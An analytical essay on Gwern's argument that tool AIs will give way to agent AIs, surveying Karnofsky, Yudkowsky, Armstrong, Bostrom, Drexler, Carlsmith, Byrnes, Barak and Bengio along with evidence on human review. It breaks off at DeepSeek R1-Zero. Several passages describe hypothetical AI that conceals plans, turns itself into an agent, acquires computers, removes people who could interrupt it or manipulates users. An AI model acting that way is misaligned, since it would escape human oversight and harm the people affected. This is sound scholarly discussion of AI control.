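# Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs": the argument, its critics and its record

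## Karnofsky's tool AI and the first replies to it

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is an essay that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, published in 2016 and has since revised, adding, for example, a remark on the language model GPT-3. It is about a proposal to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by building machines that advise and never act. A *tool AI* works out options or answers and displays them, but leaves every action to a person. An *agent AI* chooses actions and carries them out itself. An *oracle AI* only answers questions, and writers often picture it as an agent with its own goals that its makers keep confined. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools.

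Gwern treats tools, roughly, as products of *supervised learning* and agents as products of *reinforcement learning*. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict the right output from a fixed set of examples, such as labeled photographs. Language-model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, is closely related. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and its trainers reward good results. Karnofsky's original proposal distinguished tools from agents by what a program does with its result, regardless of how it was trained.

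### The proposal of 2012

The proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small charity concerned with the danger from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which it meant a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained on the forum LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. (Gwern's page misdates the post to 2013.)

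The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximize it. A good outcome therefore depended on giving the machine a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in line with what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a kind of machine that has no utility function.

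Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program plans routes far better than the driver does, but deceiving the driver would not improve its scores, because they don't depend on whether the driver follows the route.

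Karnofsky generalized the example into two instruction sets that share a first step and differ in the second. The first step is to calculate, from existing data D, which action A would maximize some parameter P.

- A tool summarizes the calculation for its user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.
- An agent executes A.

Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P large in the world, so on this account it is a category error to say that the program "wants" anything.

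All this depends on programmers being able to separate the first step from the second. Karnofsky thought they nearly always could, since every application he knew of worked that way or could easily be made to. Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* system, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring actions before executing any of them, so he thought tools should be the default picture of AGI. He also distinguished tools from oracles. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent that people hope to contain by force or an agent with a utility function so well designed that it wants to answer helpfully. He thought the second kind would be about as hard to build as a Friendly AI. A tool might misread a question and rank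 the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive.

The idea was a year old by then. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had argued about it by telephone and then for weeks by email. Karnofsky wrote out his "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of code for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The program would turn the user's request into a scoring function, loop through all possible actions, predict the outcome of each from fixed data, and report the action with the best score. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could make this program an agent by wrapping it in a trivial outer loop that queries the predictor and acts on the results, and Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true. The design is therefore safe only as long as nobody wants to add the execute step that Karnofsky left out. Tallinn thought people would want to, because groups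 with competing machines would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each machine spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner of such a machine would probably win outright and would have every reason not to let it act on its own.

In the 2012 post Karnofsky responded to three objections he had heard in conversation. One was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and that such a program would end up as an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that one could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a better tool, and that software capable of such self-improvement would probably be a powerful tool already.

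Others had told Karnofsky that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is a form of action. He answered that the tool could treat the data, D, as fixed and recommend further collection to its users. They could then give it more autonomy by dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This concedes more than it seems to, because a tool whose users withdraw review as their trust grows is gradually becoming an agent, and the definition sets no point at which they should stop.

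The remaining objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. Karnofsky did not deny this, but he wrote that a programmer that reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the proper response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute, but it doesn't answer the objection to tools.

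### Yudkowsky's reply and the AIXI exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He criticized the last line of Karnofsky's code, the instruction to report. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation is a search tree with billions of branches. A planning machine might output a DNA sequence that it predicts will code for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein folds as predicted. The user can demand plans that people understand, but then the designer must write human understanding into the scoring, which goes wrong in its own ways. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease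 is gone at no cost.

A real program also could not loop through all possible actions. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions of Rubik's Cube need at least twenty moves to solve, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in at most twenty. A machine that was better than people at planning in general would have to do such research and write such programs itself, so the seemingly simple "calculate" step would contain most of an AGI.

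Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about defaults. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move their own arms, and trading programs execute orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that consults them because it does so, while programmers leave out human advice wherever its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. This is the part of the reply that anyone can check, and the closest to what Gwern later argued. Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be the best design, and held only that this was far from obvious and that building one safely would take the same specialists.

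In the comments, Karnofsky made his proposal more exact, using the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its inputs, favoring the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. If someone had a workable approximation of AIXI, Karnofsky would have a program compute the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its likely effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would then examine the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, implement it by other means, and repeat, automating more as their confidence grew. They would use experiment for the work that the institute hoped to do with theory.

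Yudkowsky replied that AIXI cannot represent the request. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its own sense data, and nobody knows what their inner parts stand for, so it can aim at a pattern in its inputs but not at a state of the outside world. Its plans are bare motor outputs, so a printing routine would have nothing to translate. He also saw a problem with asking about a plan's effects. A plan for getting a grandmother out of a burning house may destroy her music collection, and the program has to decide whether to mention that. It can't list every effect, because the user would never finish reading, and to pick out the important ones it needs a model of what the user cares about, which is a large part of the Friendliness problem that the tool was supposed to avoid.

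Karnofsky thought ordinary software had already overcome this problem. Google Maps works from limited inputs and calculates in ways no driver could follow, but its developers still gave it a readable map. Yudkowsky doubted the analogy. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for doing that. Neither persuaded the other that very capable systems would or would not remain understandable to the people who build them, and in 2012 neither had such a system to use as an example.

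### Armstrong, Bostrom and the word "want"

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, took the reporting problem further in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He observed that the best plan for a large goal will consist of steps such as sending emails, funding laboratories and typing commands. The user judges a summary of the plan, so writing good criteria for the summary is nearly the whole problem. He did find one difference between tools and agents. An agent could carry out a plan that begins by killing people one after another, but a tool's users would stop after the second death, so a tool that looked for effective plans would never propose it. But looking for plans that users will complete also favors plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong rated the tool slightly safer than a free agent and preferred an oracle to either.

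Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool can offer is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal". The resources available for the plan include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself, and the smarter the tool is, the better this plan becomes. A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do some finite thing and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that the instruction to stop applies to the tool's own run and doesn't limit what its plan contains.

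He seems right about that, but the argument applies only to a tool that models itself as a resource and searches over plans that include it. Google Maps does neither. Armstrong added that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers had given it. That goes beyond what Karnofsky described. A program that ranks plans by what would happen if someone followed them has no incentive to get anyone to follow them. Deception becomes a danger when the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky had asked whether a useful tool could avoid doing so in the report step.

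Gwern's title echoes Armstrong's but uses "want" in a different sense. For Armstrong, the pull toward agency comes from the content of the tool's plans. For Gwern, it comes from people, because users prefer a machine that finishes the job and builders get better results from one that can act. This pressure exists even if the tool has no model of itself and no preferences, so Gwern's argument can hold even if Armstrong's fails.

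The philosopher Nick Bostrom stands between the two. Gwern quotes his book *Superintelligence* (2014) at length. Bostrom granted that people can box an oracle fairly easily and can check some of its answers with little effort. But an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, and one that worked perfectly would still give its operator immense power. His worry about tools was the search they perform. A programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can specify what counts as success and leave the software to look for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software will also plan *how* to search: which areas to explore first, what data to gather, how to spend its computing time. Such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. Agent-like behavior would then arise without anyone having designed it. Bostrom concluded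 that in that case it would be better to build an agent openly, so that the programmers could see which criteria determine its output. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before 2012, that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, in a passage that Karnofsky quoted and found vague. Karnofsky's two instruction sets do not address this point, because he separates calculating from executing and treats the calculation as free of choices.

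### Karnofsky's change of mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016, Karnofsky withdrew much of his earlier skepticism about the danger from AI. By then he was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. He had once assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of some strong counterargument, and had guessed that it was the distinction between tools and agents. A longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the details. After *Superintelligence* came out, he watched how researchers in AI and machine learning responded and saw none of them use an argument like his. That made him doubt that the distinction mattered much.

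This is evidence of what experts thought, but only weak evidence of whether tools would work. Karnofsky's technical reasons bear on that question more directly. After he learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, it seemed to him that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both techniques also appeared to make it extremely hard to see why a system produces its outputs, and his tool was supposed to show its user why. In 2012 he had considered both possibilities unlikely. He did not give up the idea, but wrote that he saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

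Gwern's essay of the same year claims that people will replace tools with agents because agents are worth more to them. It also claims that an AI that can act on the world and on its own computation and training will think better than one that cannot.

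## The economic argument: why people would replace tools with agents

Gwern's economic argument starts from the premise that people want results and settle for advice while machines cannot deliver them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he points out that drivers want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, and want good directions only as a means of getting there. Investors want money, and a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds is no use to them.

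The rest of the argument is about the *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve an AI's output before it takes effect. It has five steps:

1. Users want results, and value advice only as a means to them.
2. A human in the loop costs time and money.
3. As the AI improves, that cost becomes a larger share of the total.
4. Competitors who remove the human gain an advantage over those who don't.
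5. A world that restricts AI to tools is therefore unstable, because each participant gains by breaking the restriction.

Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". He allows that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. That makes the claim hard to refute, since a tool might survive for decades only because the law protects it. The individual steps of the argument are easier to test, especially the third and fourth.

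### How a human check comes to dominate the cost

Gwern's third step relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the whole job can never become more than 1 / (1 − *p*) times faster, because the rest of it takes as long as before.

Suppose, for example, that a job takes 60 minutes, of which 54 are work and 6 are a person's review. If an AI does the work 100 times faster, the job takes 6.54 minutes. That is about nine times faster, but the review now takes up 92 percent of the time. A better AI could save at most another 0.54 minutes, while dropping the review would save 6 and make the job about 12 times faster again. Before automation, dropping the review would have saved only a tenth of the time.

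The law describes how long one job takes, but many businesses care more about how many jobs they complete. They can hire more reviewers, or let the AI begin the next job while a person checks the last one. Review then adds wages but little delay. Those wages still become the main expense as computing gets cheaper, but a firm can pay them without falling behind a faster rival. The 12-fold gain is decisive only where someone is waiting for the result or where each step depends on the one before.

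### When a check still pays

Amdahl's law also leaves out mistakes, which are the reason for having a reviewer. On average, a check saves the error rate, times the share of errors that the reviewer catches, times the loss from an error that gets through. It pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a check costs $5 and catches half of all errors. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, the check saves money on average when an error costs more than $100. If the AI errs in 1 percent of cases, an error must cost more than $1,000. As AI improves, the case for review therefore weakens in two ways, because the check takes up a larger share of the total time and finds fewer errors. But some errors cost far more. If an error costs $1 million, the same check saves money until the AI errs in fewer than one in 100,000 cases.

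This suggests a less uniform outcome than Gwern's fifth step. People would stop reviewing outputs that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse, but keep reviewing those that could ruin them. The formula also assumes that the catch rate stays constant, which Gwern doubts. He compares reviewers to drivers who follow satellite navigation without looking up, and expects them to lose their skills until they introduce more errors than they fix. Overruling correct outputs adds losses, and once these exceed the losses that review prevents, even free review isn't worthwhile.

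### Trading, chess, YouTube and drones

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, fits the argument best. Gwern imagines a firm where one person's oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision. Better software could at most double the firm's trading speed, and it would lose to firms without such a person. He is unsurprised that Knight Capital's faulty trading software ran up ruinous losses in 2012 before staff could stop it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes much of the case for agents but agrees that the need for speed favors giving AI direct control in financial trading and missile guidance. Trading is unusual, though, because rivals can win by microseconds and a single error typically costs little.

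In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human contribution has shrunk. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program but won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. People now mostly prepare openings. Gwern cites no match records for this history, so the date is at best approximate. If he is right, human involvement during play went from useful to harmful within about a decade, in a game with fixed rules where the worst result of an error is a loss.

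YouTube is a weaker example than it looks. Its engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained to earn reward over the following hours, using a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. Gwern quotes the lead engineer, who in a 2019 talk called this "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". In YouTube's live experiments, successive refinements of the new system each raised viewing time by at most 0.85 percent, but those experiments did not measure the original switch. More importantly, the switch did not remove a human from the process. Both systems displayed videos without anyone's approval and left viewers to decide what to watch, so the recommender was a tool by Karnofsky's definition both before and after the switch.

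The purpose of the suggestions did change. The engineer explained the gain by saying that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". A system rewarded for changing what people do has an incentive to manipulate them, which Karnofsky's tool lacked, and Drexler expects competition to favor such systems wherever developers measure success by demand. YouTube is therefore better evidence that markets can push tools toward manipulating users than that markets replace tools with agents.

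Gwern has made his strongest claims about military drones. His essay says the US Air Force cannot hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operations are becoming too fast for those pilots to do more than approve what the drones decide. In late 2021 he wrote on LessWrong that the promises of human control had collapsed within a decade. He said the Pentagon now merely wanted its systems to be "equitable" or "traceable", and that autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya.

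Gwern overstates the change in US policy. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither requires a person to approve each strike, so the US had no such rule to abandon. The words Gwern mocks come from general principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 in addition to the directive. Officials had often sounded firmer than the directive, and he is right that their assurances gave little protection.

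Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The talks require consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty, and the United States has preferred nonbinding commitments. Gwern was largely right about the direction of change, though "collapsed" is the wrong word because the commitment was never firm.

### Whether people add value as checkers

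All four cases depend on how much a human reviewer contributes, which researchers have measured directly. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that in the other method, software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

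In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women and that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The AI group had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

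For most women, the clinic could therefore drop the second radiologist, and screening improved, as Gwern would predict. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial can't show whether the last human reader adds anything, which we would need to know to judge his argument.

AI usually helps the person using it, but comparisons that include AI working alone show that it often does better without the person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 results, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. In a larger set of 1,955 results,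 people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations.

The average matters less for Gwern's argument than how the results differed between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, then as AI improves, adding a person will worsen performance on more tasks, as seems to have happened in chess.

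These results don't settle the matter. They vary enormously, and the comparison is strict because an organization has to know in advance which of the two will do better. The experiments also mostly measure average performance, often with a person who sees the AI's suggestion and then decides. A hospital or bank may keep a reviewer to prevent one disaster in ten thousand cases, and that reviewer could be worth the salary even if they slightly lowered average accuracy.

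### Drexler's services and Carlsmith's estimate

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that AI will automate most tasks but denies that this requires general-purpose agents. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", customers pay for specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, so no single service needs every skill. When a new task appears, an automated development service builds a system for it. He argues that a general agent that rewrites itself would offer customers nothing extra and would hide parts that engineers could otherwise test separately.

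Gwern quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that answers an earlier form of this idea. Bostrom thought a modern economy had too many tasks for special-purpose software to cover, and expected many of them to change before anyone had finished writing the software for them. This is a good objection if human programmers write the software one task at a time, but it is weaker against Drexler, whose development service would be fast and automated.

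Drexler also replies to the argument from speed by distinguishing three roles for people in AI research. *Participation* means acting inside the research process, which can slow it down. *Guidance* means setting goals and judging results, and *monitoring* means watching what the process uses and produces so that someone can intervene. People can guide and monitor the process from outside without delaying it. In the Amdahl example, the six-minute review would run alongside the work. This is the best technical answer to Gwern's third step, but Drexler limits it to basic research, whose products don't directly affect the world. In trading or missile launches, a monitor who noticed a mistake a minute later would be too late to stop it.

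He expects people to stay in charge of high-level strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one from a menu. US nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan and still allows an immediate response. This argument seems right about urgency, but it is less helpful on how much the leader's choice adds once the leader can no longer tell which option is better, as happened to chess players.

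Drexler and Gwern disagree much less than it first appears. Drexler's services include systems that drive cars and control missiles, which are agents under the definitions used here. He does reject the idea that competition must produce a single system with general abilities and open-ended goals. But Gwern's economic argument doesn't establish that it must, since a firm can remove the human from a thousand narrow processes without building such a system. Drexler also writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that because so many people want general agents, someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it.

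In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, addressed a similar question. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Assuming that such systems become feasible by 2070, he gave an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives to build them.

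The 20 percent rests mainly on the possibility of a future like Drexler's, in which collections of specialized systems do the work, and on Carlsmith's distrust of claims that a task obviously requires some human ability, which he notes have a poor record in AI. But he also argues that modular systems can together form an agent. One system could propose plans for a company, another could predict the plans' earnings, a third could judge whether people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could hand out the work. The four would run the company together, though no single one would run it alone. People could fill some of these roles, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as they slow the rest down.

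Carlsmith's 80 percent figure measures something a little different from Gwern's claim. He counts an incentive to build agents even where nobody specifically wants one, if an agent is the most efficient way to do the job or emerges as a by-product of training. He also allows that a system that only answers questions could be a planning agent. The figure is therefore not the probability that people will stop reviewing what AI does, and he asks readers to treat all his numbers as tentative.

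### Whether good business or a ban could hold the line

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt the fourth step, that whoever removes the human wins. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were adopted slowly. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so the market discourages companies from handing over control early. Narayanan's slides on the paper list reliability, safety, organizational change and law among the limits on adoption.

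The formula for checking supports Narayanan and Kapoor up to a point, because a firm that drops a worthwhile check loses money. But the firm counts only the losses it has to bear. If a trading program destabilizes a market or a drone kills the wrong people, most of the harm falls on others, so the owner can have little reason to keep a check that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Liability law can make the owner pay for that harm, which is one reason regulation matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A company can also meet their standard for control through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, without anyone reviewing or approving individual actions. In the terms of this debate, that company would be running an agent.

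Governments might restrict agents if markets do not. Karnofsky had relied on security measures to deal with reckless builders. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) went further and argued that the incentive to build agents is a reason to stop at tools. Byrnes reasoned that however safe a design is, someone will always be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society will have to agree on a limit at some point. He thought advisory AI was a good place for it, because by then people would have most of the benefits and could ask the AI how to design a safe successor. He also argued that a ban on action, such as "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen," would be easier to state and audit than a rule about how cautious an agent must be. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn such a system into an unrestricted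 agent than to delete the safeguards from an existing agent.

Byrnes offered this proposal with low confidence, and a note he added in 2022 warns that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking. Commenters objected that the boundary was unclear. One replied that people can formally remain in the loop without making much difference. For example, an operator who runs whatever code appears on the screen without reading it would comply fully with the rule. The same commenter described a company that has profited from years of upgrades and is told that the next one would make its system a general intelligence. The company would insist that the system was still narrow AI, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes wanted to exempt narrow robots and automated systems from the ban, but admitted he wasn't sure how to draw that boundary.

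He answered that he was only claiming one coordination problem was easier than the other, and he conceded that the comparison was moot if neither could be solved. Another commenter suggested regulating computer chips, because only a few factories make them and large computing centers use enough electricity to be hard to hide. That would avoid having to define an agent, but it would restrict powerful tools as much as agents.

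## The intelligence argument: why an AI that can act might also think better

Earlier critics had said that agents would be more useful than tools. Gwern's second and more original argument is that agents would also be better even at work that seems to involve no action, such as classifying images or predicting text. All such work involves choosing where to look and how long to keep going. He expects an AI that learns to make those choices to outperform one whose programmers fixed them in advance.

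### Five levels of action

Gwern sorts the choices by how far they reach from the core of a neural network. One example from each level gives the idea:

- Within a computation, a network can decide how long to work on a problem. After each pass it either answers or goes round again. Its trainers charge it a small cost per pass, so it learns to answer easy questions quickly and spend its time on hard ones.
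- In training, a program can decide how strongly the network should adjust itself after each batch of examples.
- In choosing data, a classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat can ask for more cats.
- In designing the network, a program can try different numbers and kinds of layers, see how well each version learns, and propose a better one. Researchers otherwise do this by hand.
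- In the outside world, a system can learn from the results of what it does. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, which by Gwern's account took it from professional to superhuman level.

An *internal action* is a choice an AI makes about its own computation or training. An *external action*, such as sending a message, running code or moving money, changes something outside the AI. AlphaGo is an awkward example of external action, because its self-play took place in a simulated game and changed nothing beyond the computers running it.

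Gwern gives two reasons why such choices help. First, a model already predicts most examples well and learns almost nothing from them, while a single unfamiliar example can teach it a lot. Second, records of human behavior leave out the mistakes that people know to avoid. In Go, for example, a *ladder* is a chase across the board, and good players don't start one that would fail. Programs trained only on human games can therefore respond badly to one, while a program that explores for itself will run into the position and learn the answer.

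The other explanation is that possible sequences of actions multiply too fast to sample at random. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, and a model trained on it would have nothing to learn from. A system that tries its best movement so far, observes the result and adjusts can gradually find a grip.

An early reader objected that Tesla gathers far more driving data from its whole fleet than any one car could, so most learning would happen in advance, in large batches. Gwern replied that another million hours of highway driving is nearly worthless, and that the useful data comes from the rare situations that cause accidents. He seems right about the data, but the reader also pointed out that a company can test each new version before releasing it, and that the cars need not keep learning as they drive. A system can benefit from acting during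 training without being free to change itself afterward.

### What a learner gains by choosing its questions

In *active learning*, the learner picks which examples get labeled. As a simple example, suppose a learner must locate a threshold on a line from 0 to 1 to within 0.001. Points below the threshold are negative and points above it are positive.

If the learner receives *n* labeled points at random, it can only narrow the threshold to somewhere between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. Each of those is typically about 1/*n* from the threshold, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 points.

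A learner that picks its own questions starts by asking about 0.5. If the answer is positive, the threshold is in the lower half, so it asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining interval. After 10 answers the interval is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001.

For an error of ε, the random learner needs about 1/ε points and the active learner about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one millionth, that is about a million points compared with 20. An evenly spaced grid would do little better than random points, so the gain comes from using each answer to choose the next point.

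Real problems are rarely this favorable. The example assumes that the labels are never wrong and that there is exactly one threshold, and the advantage can shrink a great deal when labels near the threshold are unreliable. Gwern also cites more modest gains from statistics, where experiments that shift trials toward the hardest-to-measure conditions can improve on an equal split by 50 percent or more. Another problem for his argument is that this learner isn't an agent in Karnofsky's sense, since it can display its ten questions on a screen and a person can find the answers.

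### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can decline to act and merely report, so every strategy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. If *T* is the set of the tool's strategies and *A* the larger set of the agent's, then

best result in *A* ≥ best result in *T*.

Gwern attaches two conditions to this argument. The agent must have enough data to learn where actions are useless and stop taking them there. Where actions do help, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, because it shows only that agents are at least as intelligent as tools.

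The inequality holds, but it compares the best strategies that exist, and training may not find them because a larger set is harder to search. Gwern concedes much of this when he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and admits that the added choices make systems harder to build and can require much more computing power. He predicts that agents will still outperform tools as datasets and computers grow, but the proof does not support that prediction.

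The proof also compares the agent with a tool working alone, whereas Karnofsky's tool has users who can gather data for it. Together they can take external actions, and the users may know things that the agent does not, so their joint strategies are not a subset of the agent's. The agent's remaining advantage is that it can get through more rounds of trial and feedback. This hardly matters with ten questions, but AlphaGo played itself millions of times, and no person could have approved each move. In cases like that, the argument about intelligence depends on the argument about speed.

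### Whether the useful actions are the dangerous ones

A LessWrong commenter who works in high-frequency trading found it plausible that agency helps with training, but thought picking training examples was very far from full autonomy. The commenter thought nearly all of Gwern's examples looked harmless, including programs that tune a network's settings. Trading firms already run highly autonomous systems while tightly restricting what those systems can do, and the commenter expected similar restrictions to work elsewhere. Another commenter replied that such limits would be hard to specify for something like an AI manager.

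I think this is the most damaging objection to the essay's second half. Gwern wants to show that people can't keep AI from acting on the world, but most of his evidence concerns internal actions.

Internal actions are not necessarily safe. Bostrom worried that a powerful enough search might produce a plan to acquire more computers. But a program that adjusts a learning rate has no way to acquire them.

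In defending his own version of tool AI, Byrnes said that most of Gwern's reasons amount to the claim that self-improving systems are more powerful. He argued that a tool can also improve itself, though less directly, by suggesting changes that people then make.

Gwern answers that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more as it models and controls more of them. He uses Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool AI, to illustrate this. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic and therefore the data it receives. Sending each driver down the individually fastest road can make everyone slower. Google also presumably tests variations of Maps on its users to increase usage, so Gwern calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent".

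This shows that advice has effects, which nobody had denied. Whether the program chooses its advice *for* those effects is a separate question that depends on how its developers train it. A route planner that only forecasts travel times is still a tool even if a million drivers follow it, but if its developers reward it for increasing usage, it has begun to act on its users, as YouTube's recommender did.

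### Barak's forklift and Bengio's scientist

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from prediction rather than action. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. But he assumes that intelligence grows with training computation, and it is hard to use computation faster than by predicting a fixed body of text. A model can make trillions of predictions and check each one immediately, whereas a system that acts has to wait for a result. On his account, an agent that trades stocks would consist of a huge predictor, which used 99.9 percent of the computation, and a thin layer that applies it to trading. The predictor is the "forklift" of the title because it supplies the intelligence for whatever task people choose.

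The 99.9 percent figure is out of date. By mid-2025, outside estimates suggested that xAI had spent nearly as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining. Gwern disputes that the predictor is free of agency, because people wrote the text it learns from, and a model that learns to predict what people do is learning to imitate agents. Barak's underlying point, that action is an inefficient way to acquire general knowledge, does not depend on either claim.

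Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that makes predictions but does not act as an agent. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system would not commit to one explanation when several fit. It would have no goals in the world. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and block the action if that risk was too high.

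Most of the internal actions Gwern describes are compatible with this design. A Scientist AI could spend longer on hard questions, and could identify the experiment that would best distinguish two theories while leaving people to run it. It would do worse where progress takes thousands of quick experiments. The 2025 paper describes and argues for the design but presents no trained system to compare with the best agents, so it doesn't test the central hope of strong inference without agency.

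### What reinforcement learning has added

Language models offer a better test than anything available in 2016, because developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model wrote out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and a program rewarded correct results. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

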